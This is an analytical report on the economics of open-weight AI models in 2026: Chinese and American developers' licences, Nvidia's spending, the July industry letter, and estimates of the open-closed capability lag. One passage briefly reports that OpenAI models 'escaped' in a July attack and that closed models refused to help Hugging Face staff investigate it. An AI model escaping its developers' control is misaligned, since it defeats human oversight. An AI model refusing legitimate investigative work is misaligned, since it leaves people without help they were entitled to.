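It is hard to tell how much investors respond to a model's openness and how much to its quality. K3 would have impressed them even if Moonshot had kept it closed, and *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to list before K3 came out. In February, Zhipu put a model on OpenRouter anonymously. When it claimed the model five days later, its shares rose more than 38% in a day. By then investors knew that programmers liked the model,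 so the open weights may have contributed little to the rise.

The failure of Moonshot's first model is better evidence that openness helps, since the company responded by changing its policy. But this is only one case, and its later models were also much stronger. Attention probably matters most to companies that few foreigners have heard of, such as Moonshot before programmers began using Kimi for its low cost.

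### Cloud sales, shared research and the state

Alibaba has the clearest commercial motive. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models "drive demand for AI" and that customers will then need computing to train and run them. Tsai contrasts companies like Alibaba with those that only develop models, which have trouble earning money from open releases. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and its revenue from AI products at least doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of this growth to developers who build on Qwen and rent Alibaba's computers. Some of the growth would have come anyway, because demand for AI was rising everywhere. Still, Tsai's explanation fits Alibaba's business and results, and Jamison and Yu found a clear short-term gain from openness only for Alibaba.

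Chinese developers also learn from one another's releases. In *How open model ecosystems compound*, Lambert (2026) cites estimates that about 80% of the computing behind a leading model goes into research and the rest into the final training run. If a laboratory could avoid a quarter of its research computing because rivals had published the results, it would save about 20% of the total, as much as the final run uses. Lambert thinks such savings could let Chinese laboratories keep going for longer than outsiders expect.

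This helps explain how they can afford to train models, but not why any one of them publishes its weights. A laboratory saves money when its rivals publish, whether or not it publishes too, and a technical report can pass on a method without the weights. In August 2025, after K2's release, Yang said that releasing weights does not help improve the underlying model. Yang thought the benefit was finding more customers, such as a startup that trains K2 further to do legal work.

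The Chinese government has encouraged openness in its public statements. The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025, which aims to spread AI throughout the economy, calls for a thriving open source community. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping again urged openness and also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as the government's usual insistence on both development and security, with the balance between them still undecided.

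Financial support has been more limited. Provincial governments offer vouchers that cover 20% to 50% of the cloud costs of training a model, but ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported in April 2026 that no funding specifically for open source had appeared. The state is also unlikely to have initiated the open releases, because officials began talking about open source after developers had started releasing models. Kotasthane and colleagues know of no evidence that the government played a part in DeepSeek's breakthrough. State approval may make it awkward for a company to abandon openness completely, but it did not stop several companies from closing models in the spring of 2026.

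### The closures of spring 2026

Around the beginning of April, Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as services on its own cloud. Zhipu announced that GLM-5-Turbo would be closed. MiniMax published the weights of M2.7, but under a licence that allowed personal projects and non-profit research, not free commercial use.

The three companies faced different pressures. Alibaba could sell more of its cloud services if they were the only place to get its best model. Cloud companies, meanwhile, could profit from a model MiniMax had paid to develop. The programming site BestHub attributes MiniMax's decision to cheap "Coding Plans", subscriptions through which the clouds of Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance sold access to open models at prices the models' developers could not match. This explanation is plausible, but it does not come from MiniMax.

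ChinaTalk concluded that Chinese developers were closing their models because they needed to make money. They had far less capital than American laboratories, and ChinaTalk expected them to use closed models to attract investors. It expected open releases to continue, but mostly of smaller models or models weaker than China's best. It thought even a spectacular new model from DeepSeek would not change the economics for other Chinese developers.

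Over the next five months, Chinese developers released or promised to release the weights of some of the strongest models in China, contrary to what ChinaTalk had expected. MiniMax released M3's weights on 12 June, and Moonshot released K3's in July. On 3 August Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, which it called its most powerful model, and promised to publish the weights the following week (Zhang 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, in the state-owned *Global Times*). Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash by the end of August.

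ChinaTalk was right about the financial pressure but did not predict that developers would respond by charging hosts. The table lists the terms of recent models alongside Epoch's estimates of revenue in September 2026. The estimates for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of model access.

| Developer | AI revenue, annual rate | Recent model | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion | Seedance 2.0 (video) | Closed |
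| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | Qwen3.8-Max | Public weights, commercial restrictions |
| Zhipu | $1.8 billion | GLM-5.3-Flash | Public weights, MIT licence |
| Moonshot | about $1 billion | Kimi K3 | Public weights, large hosts must negotiate |
| DeepSeek | about $1 billion | V4 series | Public weights, permissive |
| MiniMax | about $0.8 billion | M3 | Public weights, commercial restrictions |

MiniMax's terms for M3 resemble Moonshot's but place requirements on smaller commercial users too. Both companies set a $20 million threshold, which MiniMax applies to the yearly revenue of the product that uses the model and Moonshot applies to the whole company's. Commercial users below the threshold still have to notify MiniMax once and display the words "Built with MiniMax M3".

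*China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026), published the day after Moonshot released K3, reports Goldman Sachs' view that Chinese laboratories could turn to "paid weights", charging cloud companies for the right to host their models. Such a licence is a compromise between the developers' motives, because foreign customers can still run the model where they like and programmers can still try it for free, while the developer gets a share of the income from hosting. How well it works depends partly on whether courts find that copyright protects weights, which is unsettled. If it does not, a host could try to ignore the licence, although a large American cloud company that wants early access to the next model has a reason to sign anyway.

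Zhipu's MIT licence looks like an exception to this trend. 钛媒体 argues that Zhipu can let anyone deploy its model because it sells most of its access directly, and programmers who get used to the model elsewhere will end up as its customers. Epoch's figures do not support this so far, since most of the traffic moved away from Zhipu within three weeks. A simpler explanation is that Zhipu loses little revenue with each customer who leaves, because GLM-5.3-Flash costs a tenth as much as the full GLM-5.3. Meta made a similar choice with Glimmer. Zhipu also earns money from other companies' hosting. Amazon added the full GLM-5.3 to its cloud in the autumn, and a Chinese news report says that Zhipu receives a share of the revenue.

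The free trial also let Zhipu observe how its model handled real work, which it cannot do when people download the model and run it themselves. For six days before the release, Zhipu offered GLM-5.3-Flash for free under the name Ox Alpha, and more than 500,000 people used it in 13 million sessions. Zhipu had to pay for all the computing.

### Why DeepSeek stayed permissive

DeepSeek gives up more revenue than the other developers by letting anyone host its models for free. Of every $100 that OpenRouter's customers spend on DeepSeek models, about $8 goes to DeepSeek. If it could collect 30% of the other $92, the share Moonshot hopes to get from large clouds, it would receive almost $28 more, and its income from OpenRouter would more than quadruple. Some hosts would drop its models instead of paying, but DeepSeek could lose many of them and still earn more than it does now.

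One reason is that DeepSeek depends less on this income. It earns a high margin on the access it sells. It uses more than 70% of its computing for training, so it would have to divert chips from research to win back the customers who now use other hosts. Investors already value it very highly relative to its revenue, so a little more income from licensing might not matter much to them.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also gives a non-commercial reason. He said in a 2024 interview that closed models offer only a temporary advantage and that open source is "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", which earns a company respect. Founders often speak this way about decisions that also suit their business. Liang's account still deserves more weight than a similar statement from Alibaba would, because DeepSeek has kept its permissive terms, at a visible cost, while the companies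 around it tightened theirs. The policy may not last, however. DeepSeek has already raised its prices sharply, and it could change its licence as easily as Moonshot did.

### Why ByteDance stayed mostly closed

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has the largest AI revenue of the six and has kept most of its leading models private, even though several of the motives for release apply to it as much as to Alibaba. Its cloud business, Volcano Engine, would benefit from more demand for computing, and the state gives it the same encouragement.

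ByteDance has a much larger audience than its rivals. Its chatbot, Doubao, has about 380 million monthly users, compared with 170 million for Alibaba's Qwen app and 130 million for DeepSeek's. ByteDance can put a new model in front of a large part of China's population by updating an app, so it does not need to publish free weights to get noticed, as Moonshot had to. It can also collect records of how hundreds of millions of people use the model, and earn money indirectly through advertising and its other services.

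Tencent and Baidu were in a similar position in April 2026. Both have big consumer businesses, and ChinaTalk reported that both kept their leading language models closed. This fits Habibi's prediction that a company that needs little outside help has less reason to release its models. It also shows that owning a cloud is not enough to make a company release its strongest models, because all three companies have one. Alibaba's cloud is larger, so it has more to gain when other companies build on its models.

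ByteDance's cloud can also profit from open models without releasing any of its own. Its Coding Plan sells access to models that other companies trained, so it already gets some of the benefit of openness while its competitors pay for it, as one would expect from Lerner and Tirole's argument about shared costs.

Four large companies are too few to show that audience is the deciding factor. Alibaba could be another test. If its Qwen app grows to Doubao's size and Alibaba then keeps its largest models private, a large audience would seem to matter more than a large cloud business. If Alibaba continues to publish them, cloud sales are probably the stronger motive.

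## Why do chip makers, cloud companies and closed laboratories support open weights?

Alibaba publishes models partly to sell cloud computing. Nvidia, the American company whose chips run most of the world's AI models, publishes them partly to sell chips, since it can sell more when more people run AI models. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter ending in October 2026. Nvidia writes in its annual report that it has sped up its open model releases "in support of market development". Its slides from a 2026 conference quote the consultancy Bain: "Open ecosystems drive hardware adoption."

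### Why Nvidia wants many customers

*Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) argues that Nvidia pays for open models to avoid depending on a few very large customers, who could develop their own chips and reduce its profits. Growing demand for AI does not explain this spending, because closed models need chips too.

Designing a chip costs a large fixed sum, D. If each chip a company makes for itself saves it an amount s, and it needs n chips, designing one pays when

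n × s > D

Suppose designing a custom chip costs $1 billion and saves $5,000 per chip compared with buying from Nvidia. The design pays for itself if a company needs more than 200,000 chips. A single laboratory that needs a million would save $5 billion, so it should design its own. If ten smaller companies each need 100,000, each would save only $500 million, so all ten keep buying from Nvidia. Total demand is the same in both cases, but Nvidia keeps its sales only in the second. Open models help bring about the second case because companies can run them without being giant laboratories.

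Nvidia already faces this threat. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held that August, an analyst pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both designing chips, and that OpenAI had just presented one called Jalapeño. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, replied that such chips mostly run finished models for a single cloud or service, whereas Nvidia's work in any cloud and at every stage from preparing data to running the model. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, described a large market of "customers with no interest in designing their own custom silicon". Sales to smaller cloud companies, businesses and governments grew 25% from the previous quarter to $40 billion, while sales to the largest cloud companies grew 13% to $49 billion.

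Nvidia disclosed that four direct customers provided 61% of its revenue in the quarter ending in October 2025. Direct customers include manufacturers that build the chips into servers and sell those servers to others, so the figure does not show how many companies end up using the chips.

Open models only partly solve this problem, because many companies that use them rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which design their own AI chips. Open models also cannot do much for Nvidia's sales in the short run, because it already sells every chip it can supply and expects shortages to last until at least the end of its fiscal year in January 2028. The benefit would come later, when chips are easier to get and Nvidia has to compete harder for buyers.

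The shortage also weakens the common claim that competition between hosts pushes the price of using open models down to the cost of computing. Lambert reports that hosting companies are struggling to get enough chips, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI buy so many, and that they compete little on margins as a result.

### What Nvidia spends

Nvidia's main open models are the Nemotron family. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that the company will spend $26 billion on open weight models over five years, based on a securities filing and executives' interviews with WIRED. But the filing appears to support a weaker claim. According to AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, the $26 billion is the value of Nvidia's contracts to rent cloud computing, which the filing says will support "research and development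 efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". DGX Cloud is a computing service that Nvidia sells.

By August the contracts had grown to $29 billion (GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*). Kress said at the time that these contracts and Nvidia's data centre leases supported all of its research, from chip design to software for self-driving cars, as well as the open models (Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia financial results for Q226 FY27*). Open models therefore account for an unknown part of the $29 billion.

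Nvidia could easily justify spending even the full $26 billion. It kept about 75% of its sales as gross profit in mid-2026, so it would need roughly $35 billion in extra sales to recover the money, which is what its data centre business sells in a month. A release programme would pay for itself if it raised chip sales by one or two percent over five years, and an effect that small would be almost impossible for outsiders, or even Nvidia, to detect.

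Nvidia has put even more money into closed developers. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It expected about a quarter of the next year's business to come from laboratories it was helping with investments or credit. When an analyst asked whether the rise of open models was good or bad for the company, Huang said that the world would need both kinds. One would expect this answer from Nvidia, since it sells chips to both open and closed developers and owns shares in the closed ones.

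### What happens when the sponsor leaves

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia named Kress interim chief executive the same day. The resignation followed press reports about his personal relationships and had no obvious connection to open models, but it removed the most powerful American supporter of those models. He had lobbied against restrictions on Chinese open models and used Nvidia's money to fund or buy companies that work on open ones, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

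Several of those deals were unfinished. Nvidia was expected to invest in Thinking Machines, an American developer of open models, and was discussing a partnership with Reflection. It had also agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia already trained open models itself. If the deals closed, it would also finance two other American developers of them and own the site where most people download them.

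Lambert expects the funding to end. Nvidia's financial interest in open models is unchanged, but Lambert sees them as the kind of bet a founder like Huang makes, and thinks the company will now focus on stability and delivering to customers. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026) reports that Kress had challenged some of Huang's large commitments, but its example is a proposed $250 billion plan, eventually reduced to $120 billion, to support an OpenAI data centre project. Caution about such spending would hurt closed laboratories at least as much as open ones.

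Nvidia has announced no changes so far. On 17 November Kress told analysts that the company remained committed to open models and that the Hugging Face purchase was going ahead (IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026)). On 1 December Nvidia announced that the first model of its next generation, Nemotron 4 Super, would come out in early 2027. Work on that model must have begun well before Huang left, so the announcement is weak evidence of what Nvidia will fund without him. The budget for the generation after Nemotron 4 will be better evidence.

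The theory of complements predicted that Nvidia would want open models to exist, but not how much it would spend on them, which seems to have depended heavily on one man's judgement. Money may not be the main constraint on competing with the best open models. Lambert quotes Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that a few billion dollars would not be enough to beat Kimi or DeepSeek, because most of the best researchers already work at a handful of large laboratories. Lambert thinks Nemotron had good people and the right ambition but has not yet succeeded.

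### Why OpenAI and Google give away small models

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, in versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights, under the permissive Apache licence. Google does the same with Gemma, now in its fourth generation. Both companies keep their best models closed.

A small model earns little in fees whether or not its developer releases its weights, because many free models of that size were already available by 2025. Even a slight benefit therefore justifies a release, as Lerner and Tirole's conditions imply.

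Open weights could bring closed laboratories customers who would otherwise go elsewhere. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company will never pay for OpenAI's closed models to read them. If it runs OpenAI's open weight gpt-oss on its own machines, its programmers get used to OpenAI's way of doing things and may choose OpenAI for other work. Google also sells cloud computing and supplies the software for most of the world's phones, so it can profit from small models that run on either.

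Huang described a similar division of labour from the buyer's side. He encourages Nvidia's own staff to rent strong models from the cloud wherever they can, but he thinks every large company also needs specialized models of its own, which it can build on open ones. This suits a closed developer as long as the open model stays clearly weaker. If gpt-oss became good enough for most office work, it would take customers from OpenAI's cheaper paid models. A company in this position can sincerely support open weights and still have a strong reason to limit how good its own open models are.

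### What Amazon, Mistral and Thinking Machines sell

**Amazon** profits from open models mostly by hosting those that other companies release. It offers Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and in August it agreed to add Nemotron. Nvidia announced that agreement together with Amazon's plan to install two million more Nvidia chips, so both companies benefited. Amazon has little need to give away a strong model of its own while other companies do so.

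**Mistral**, a French developer, has no other business to fund its models. It sells access to its models, a chatbot, and help for companies and governments that want to run AI on their own machines. Public weights advertise that last service by letting customers test a model before signing a contract, but they also let customers hire someone else to install it.

**Thinking Machines** sells Tinker, a service customers use to train open models on their own data. It released its first open model, Inkling, in July 2026. Lambert calls a later one, Inkling 2 Small, the best Western open weight model in some time, though still far behind Moonshot's latest. Because the company charges for training, it loses less than Mistral when another firm hosts its model. But it competes with Fireworks and others for the training work.

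Of Amazon, Mistral and Thinking Machines, only Amazon would clearly make money from open models without training any. The other two need income from services to grow faster than the cost of training, so losing Nvidia's investment would matter more to Thinking Machines than any change in token prices.

### The letter of July 2026

On Friday 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published a letter in support of open weights. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports. The version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 270 signatories. They include Amazon, IBM, Mistral, Reflection and Hugging Face, the chip makers AMD and Intel, hosts such as Together and Fireworks, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz. Many other signatories, such as Uber, Spotify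 and Siemens, mainly buy AI and want it to be cheap. Anthropic and Apple did not sign.

The signatories ask American policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing, to invest in shared data, tools and tests for training models, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation as a normal technique and ask for narrow legal remedies when someone unlawfully extracts value from a closed model.

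They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of released weights and modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many outside researchers can find faults that one company would miss, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

The letter does not oblige signatories to release models, which helps explain how OpenAI and Google could sign it. It recommends "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using cheaper, specialized models for everything else. A company that sells its frontier model and gives away a small one can easily agree with that. The passage on distillation was harder for OpenAI to accept, because it had been lobbying for help against the practice, but the exception for unlawful extraction allowed it to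 keep lobbying.

The following Monday, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members included Thinking Machines and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The alliance wants governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The timing was good for anyone worried about new restrictions, because the White House was debating how to respond to Chinese open models and Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights by that day.

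### Does a company's income predict its position?

Axios observed that the way a company makes money "can help predict its position on open-weight AI". Companies that sell chips and other infrastructure benefit from having more models available, while those that sell closed models benefit from having fewer. The table applies this rule to nine companies.

| Company | Main income | Its own models | Position in July 2026 | Does the position fit? |
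|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips for data centres | Releases Nemotron | Signed, launched the alliance | Yes |
| Amazon | Online shopping, cloud computing | Mainly hosts other companies' open models | Signed | Yes |
| Microsoft | Software, cloud computing | Releases small models | Signed | Yes |
| Meta | Advertising | Releases some, keeps the strongest closed | Signed | Yes |
| Thinking Machines | Training models for customers | Releases Inkling | Joined the alliance, did not sign | Yes |
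| Mistral | Model access and related services | Releases many of its models | Signed | Partly |
| Google | Advertising | Releases small models, keeps the best closed | Signed | Partly |
| OpenAI | Access to closed models | Releases small models, keeps the best closed | Signed | No |
| Anthropic | Access to closed models | Releases none | Did not sign, sceptical | Yes |

Axios's rule fails most clearly for OpenAI, which earns its money in much the same way as Anthropic but took the opposite side. Apple, which is not in the table, is a milder failure. It sells computers that run open models well, so the rule would have put it among the signatories. Apple did not sign, but a company may stay silent for many reasons without being opposed. Google could count for or against the rule, depending on whether one looks at its cloud business or its sales of access to Gemini.

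That flexibility weakens the rule. Axios proposed it after the letter came out, when the companies' positions were already known. Most large technology companies also have several sources of income, so anyone applying the rule can pick the one that fits. A fair test would classify the companies before the next dispute and then check which positions they take.

The rule fits what companies do with their strongest models better than it fits what they sign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their strongest models and keep them closed. Meta began withholding its best models at about the time it began charging for them. A company gives up almost nothing by signing a letter, and refusing may annoy customers and programmers, so signatures are weaker evidence than releases. Elastic also signed, five years after it restricted its own licence to keep Amazon from selling its software.

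Some of the organizations that supply evidence on open models have also taken sides. Mozilla, Vercel and Databricks, which publish figures on the use of open models, signed the letter, as did Lambert's publication, Interconnects AI. Menlo Ventures, whose figures are the least favorable to open models, invests in Anthropic.

### Interested parties can still be right

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that open weight models become harder to control as they become more capable, because nobody can revoke or update weights after their release. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because strong free models limit what it can charge and it was preparing to sell shares to the public when the letter came out.

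Nvidia argues that the risks of open models "are not unique to open systems" and that defenders respond more slowly when they cannot inspect and run advanced AI on their own computers. It would sell more of those computers if governments agreed. Nvidia also owns shares in closed laboratories, so its interests are mixed. Anthropic's may be mixed too. Axios suggests that restrictions on open models could make AI more expensive and slow its adoption, which might hurt the margins of closed laboratories such as Anthropic.

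A speaker's interest in a conclusion makes their statement weaker evidence for it, but has no bearing on whether it is true. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that releasing a certain model would be dangerous, and a seller of closed models then warns against it. If the seller would give that warning 95% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it is not, the official should raise the estimate to only about 54%. Lowering it below 50%, as people do when they treat a commercial motive as a refutation, would be a mistake. If the warning came instead from a chip maker that profits from the release, and that would give it 30% of the time when the danger is real and 5% when it is not, the estimate should rise to about 86%.

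Statements against a company's interest therefore deserve particular attention, and the July letter contains one. In it, more than 270 organizations that want open models to flourish agreed that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. This is Amodei's main premise, so both sides accept it. Nvidia's side also has good support for its main premise, because closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff investigate the July attack. The models that escaped belonged to OpenAI and their weights had never been public, so Axios seems wrong to call that attack a live test of Amodei's argument.

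The two sides still disagree about the marginal risk of a particular release and how much it would help defenders. Neither company's reasoning settles these questions, and commercial interests can do the most damage here because a company can choose which incidents and tests to publish. An official can correct for this by asking both sides for the results they left out, or by paying someone with no stake in the answer to repeat the tests.

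## How far ahead can open weight releases be predicted?

A forecast of open weight releases has to cover whether any developer will release a model with a given capability, when it will happen, which developer it will be, and what licence it will choose. In 2026 outsiders could say months ahead that someone would probably release an open weight model matching a new closed one, and roughly when. They usually learned which company it would be only a week or two before the weights appeared.

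### How researchers measure the lag

Estimates of timing start from the lag, which is how long after a closed model an open weight model reaches the same capability level. Researchers measure it by giving both kinds of model the same tests, finding the closed model that the open one matches, and counting the months between their releases.

Epoch AI measures how far open weight models lag behind closed ones using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual cases varied much more. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 scored as high as the best closed model of its time.

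For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. This is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch had changed its method. The result also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

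The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as CAISI, treats models like students sitting an exam. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI finds the scores that best fit the models' results and compares each Chinese model with the trend for the best American ones. On its published scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 in April 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier.

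CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for Zhipu's June 2026 model, which matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking ability.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published estimates of the lag between open weight and closed models for hacking only. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks, but only one that was almost seven months old on simulated attacks against whole networks. Through most of 2025, UK AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later estimates, one for hacking and one for a test of furniture assembly from photographs.

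| Measured by | Date | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
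| UK AISI | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimated lag depends greatly on the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's results, it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on four of CAISI's tests.

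| Test | Tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46 | 63 | 79 |

V4 Pro was 1 and 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the two public tests, and 16 and 17 points behind on the other two. One explanation is that developers train for the benchmarks they know, which raises scores more than underlying ability. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert writes that Chinese developers focus on benchmarks slightly more than American ones, because they need to appear close to the frontier to raise money and win users. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, so its estimate of four months may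 be too short.

Training for benchmarks may not explain the whole difference. PortBench requires a long series of correct steps, and V4 Pro may be worse at that kind of work. DeepSeek also chose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its tests in advance. CAISI's estimate of GLM-5.2's lag in hacking is at the short end of UK AISI's range, which is some evidence that CAISI doesn't exaggerate the American lead, even though it is part of the US Department of Commerce.

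Researchers also measure the lag from different starting dates. Suppose a closed model is released on 1 January, a clearly better closed model on 1 March, and an open model that matches the first one on 1 June. The time from release to release is five months. Epoch says its 2026 method counts from the last day on which the best closed model was not clearly better than the current best open model, which gives three months on 1 June. That figure then grows by a day every day until a stronger open model is released. Someone who wants to know when a new capability will become freely available needs the time from release to release.

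All these estimates leave out closed models that outsiders cannot test. Epoch notes that closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Suppose a company finishes a model in November and launches it in January, and an open model matches it in May. The measured lag is four months, although the capability has existed for six.

### From a lag to a date

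If a closed model first demonstrates a capability in January and the lag is four months, an open model will have it in May. The date moves to September with a lag of eight months (CAISI's figure for V4 Pro) and to November with a lag of ten months (the top of UK AISI's range for 2025). From these estimates, we can predict little more than that an open model will probably gain the capability between May and November.

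A forecast also has to specify which capability it covers. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index when it launched in October 2026. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, so there was almost no lag by that measure. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights. If other developers do the same, open weight models could stay far behind in hacking while they catch up in general capability.

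Sudden advances are harder to predict than steady ones. UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It warned that its estimate of four to seven months did not show whether open models would repeat those jumps.

By August, Zhipu seems to have come close to Mythos Preview on at least one test. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, and Zhipu reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 (KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026)). Zhipu and CAISI ran the test separately, but their results for GLM-5.2 were three points apart, so the comparison is probably not far off. It suggests a lag of four to five months on this test, shorter than the six to seven months in Epoch's broader measure of hacking ability.

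A model is also published before most people can run it. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Why a group is easier to predict than a company

Suppose five developers could each match a particular closed model, and each has a 40% chance of releasing the weights within a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one release is about 92%. The best yes-or-no forecast for any one developer is that it won't release, and that forecast will be wrong 40% of the time. A forecast that at least one of the five will release will be wrong only about 8% of the time.

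This also means that one company's change of policy makes little difference. If one of the five stops releasing models, the chance of at least one release falls from 92% to 87%.

The events of 2026 support this reasoning. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open weight model when Zhipu released it in June. Moonshot's K3 overtook it in July, and in August GLM-5.3 matched K3 on the Artificial Analysis index (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the top open model on that index on 20 October came from Xiaomi, a phone maker. Three days later, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. A forecaster in May could reasonably have expected open models to keep improving at about this pace, but would have had trouble predicting that Xiaomi would take the lead.

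In November 2025, CAISI noticed that the number of Chinese companies at the open weight frontier was growing. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed in April 2026 therefore slowed open models much less than it would have in 2024, when much of Azoulay and colleagues' hope for openness depended on Meta.

The calculation's weakness is that it assumes the developers' decisions are independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an event that stops all five from releasing, and each still has a 40% chance of releasing if the event does not happen. The chance of at least one release is then 0.7 × 92%, or about 65%. Doubling the number of developers to ten raises it only to about 70%. Studying what could stop all of them is therefore more useful than refining the estimate for each company.

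Several events could do that, or at least affect most of the strongest developers:

- **A Chinese rule.** China's Ministry of Commerce proposed in October 2026 that companies should need approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert thought people had overreacted, because the proposal provides for automatic approval of open source technology, but the government could tighten such a system later.
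- **A loss of funding.** Most of these developers spend more than they earn and depend on investors, who could all become cautious at once.
- **A shortage of chips.** New export controls or a supply failure could delay many training runs. The effect would be uneven, since Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.5 model entirely on Chinese hardware (Techkoll's *Meituan släpper öppna vikter till LongCat-2.5, tränad på kinesiska chip* (2026)).
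- **A serious incident.** If someone used an open model to cause great harm, developers and governments in many countries might reconsider at the same time.
- **A technical advantage for closed developers.** Lambert thinks they may pull ahead by training on feedback from people who use their coding tools. Open developers get much less of this because people run their models elsewhere.

Other shocks affect only one company. In October the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement, which gave neither Moonshot nor Zhipu a reason to stop releasing open weights.

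Nobody has measured the 30%, and some of the five events above would not stop releases completely. If Chinese developers withdrew, American and European ones would still publish weights, though probably with a longer lag. For example, Reflection released Beam 1.0 in autumn 2026, which Brand and Lambert call the strongest American model under a permissive licence, though not the smartest open model available.

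### Predicting the licence

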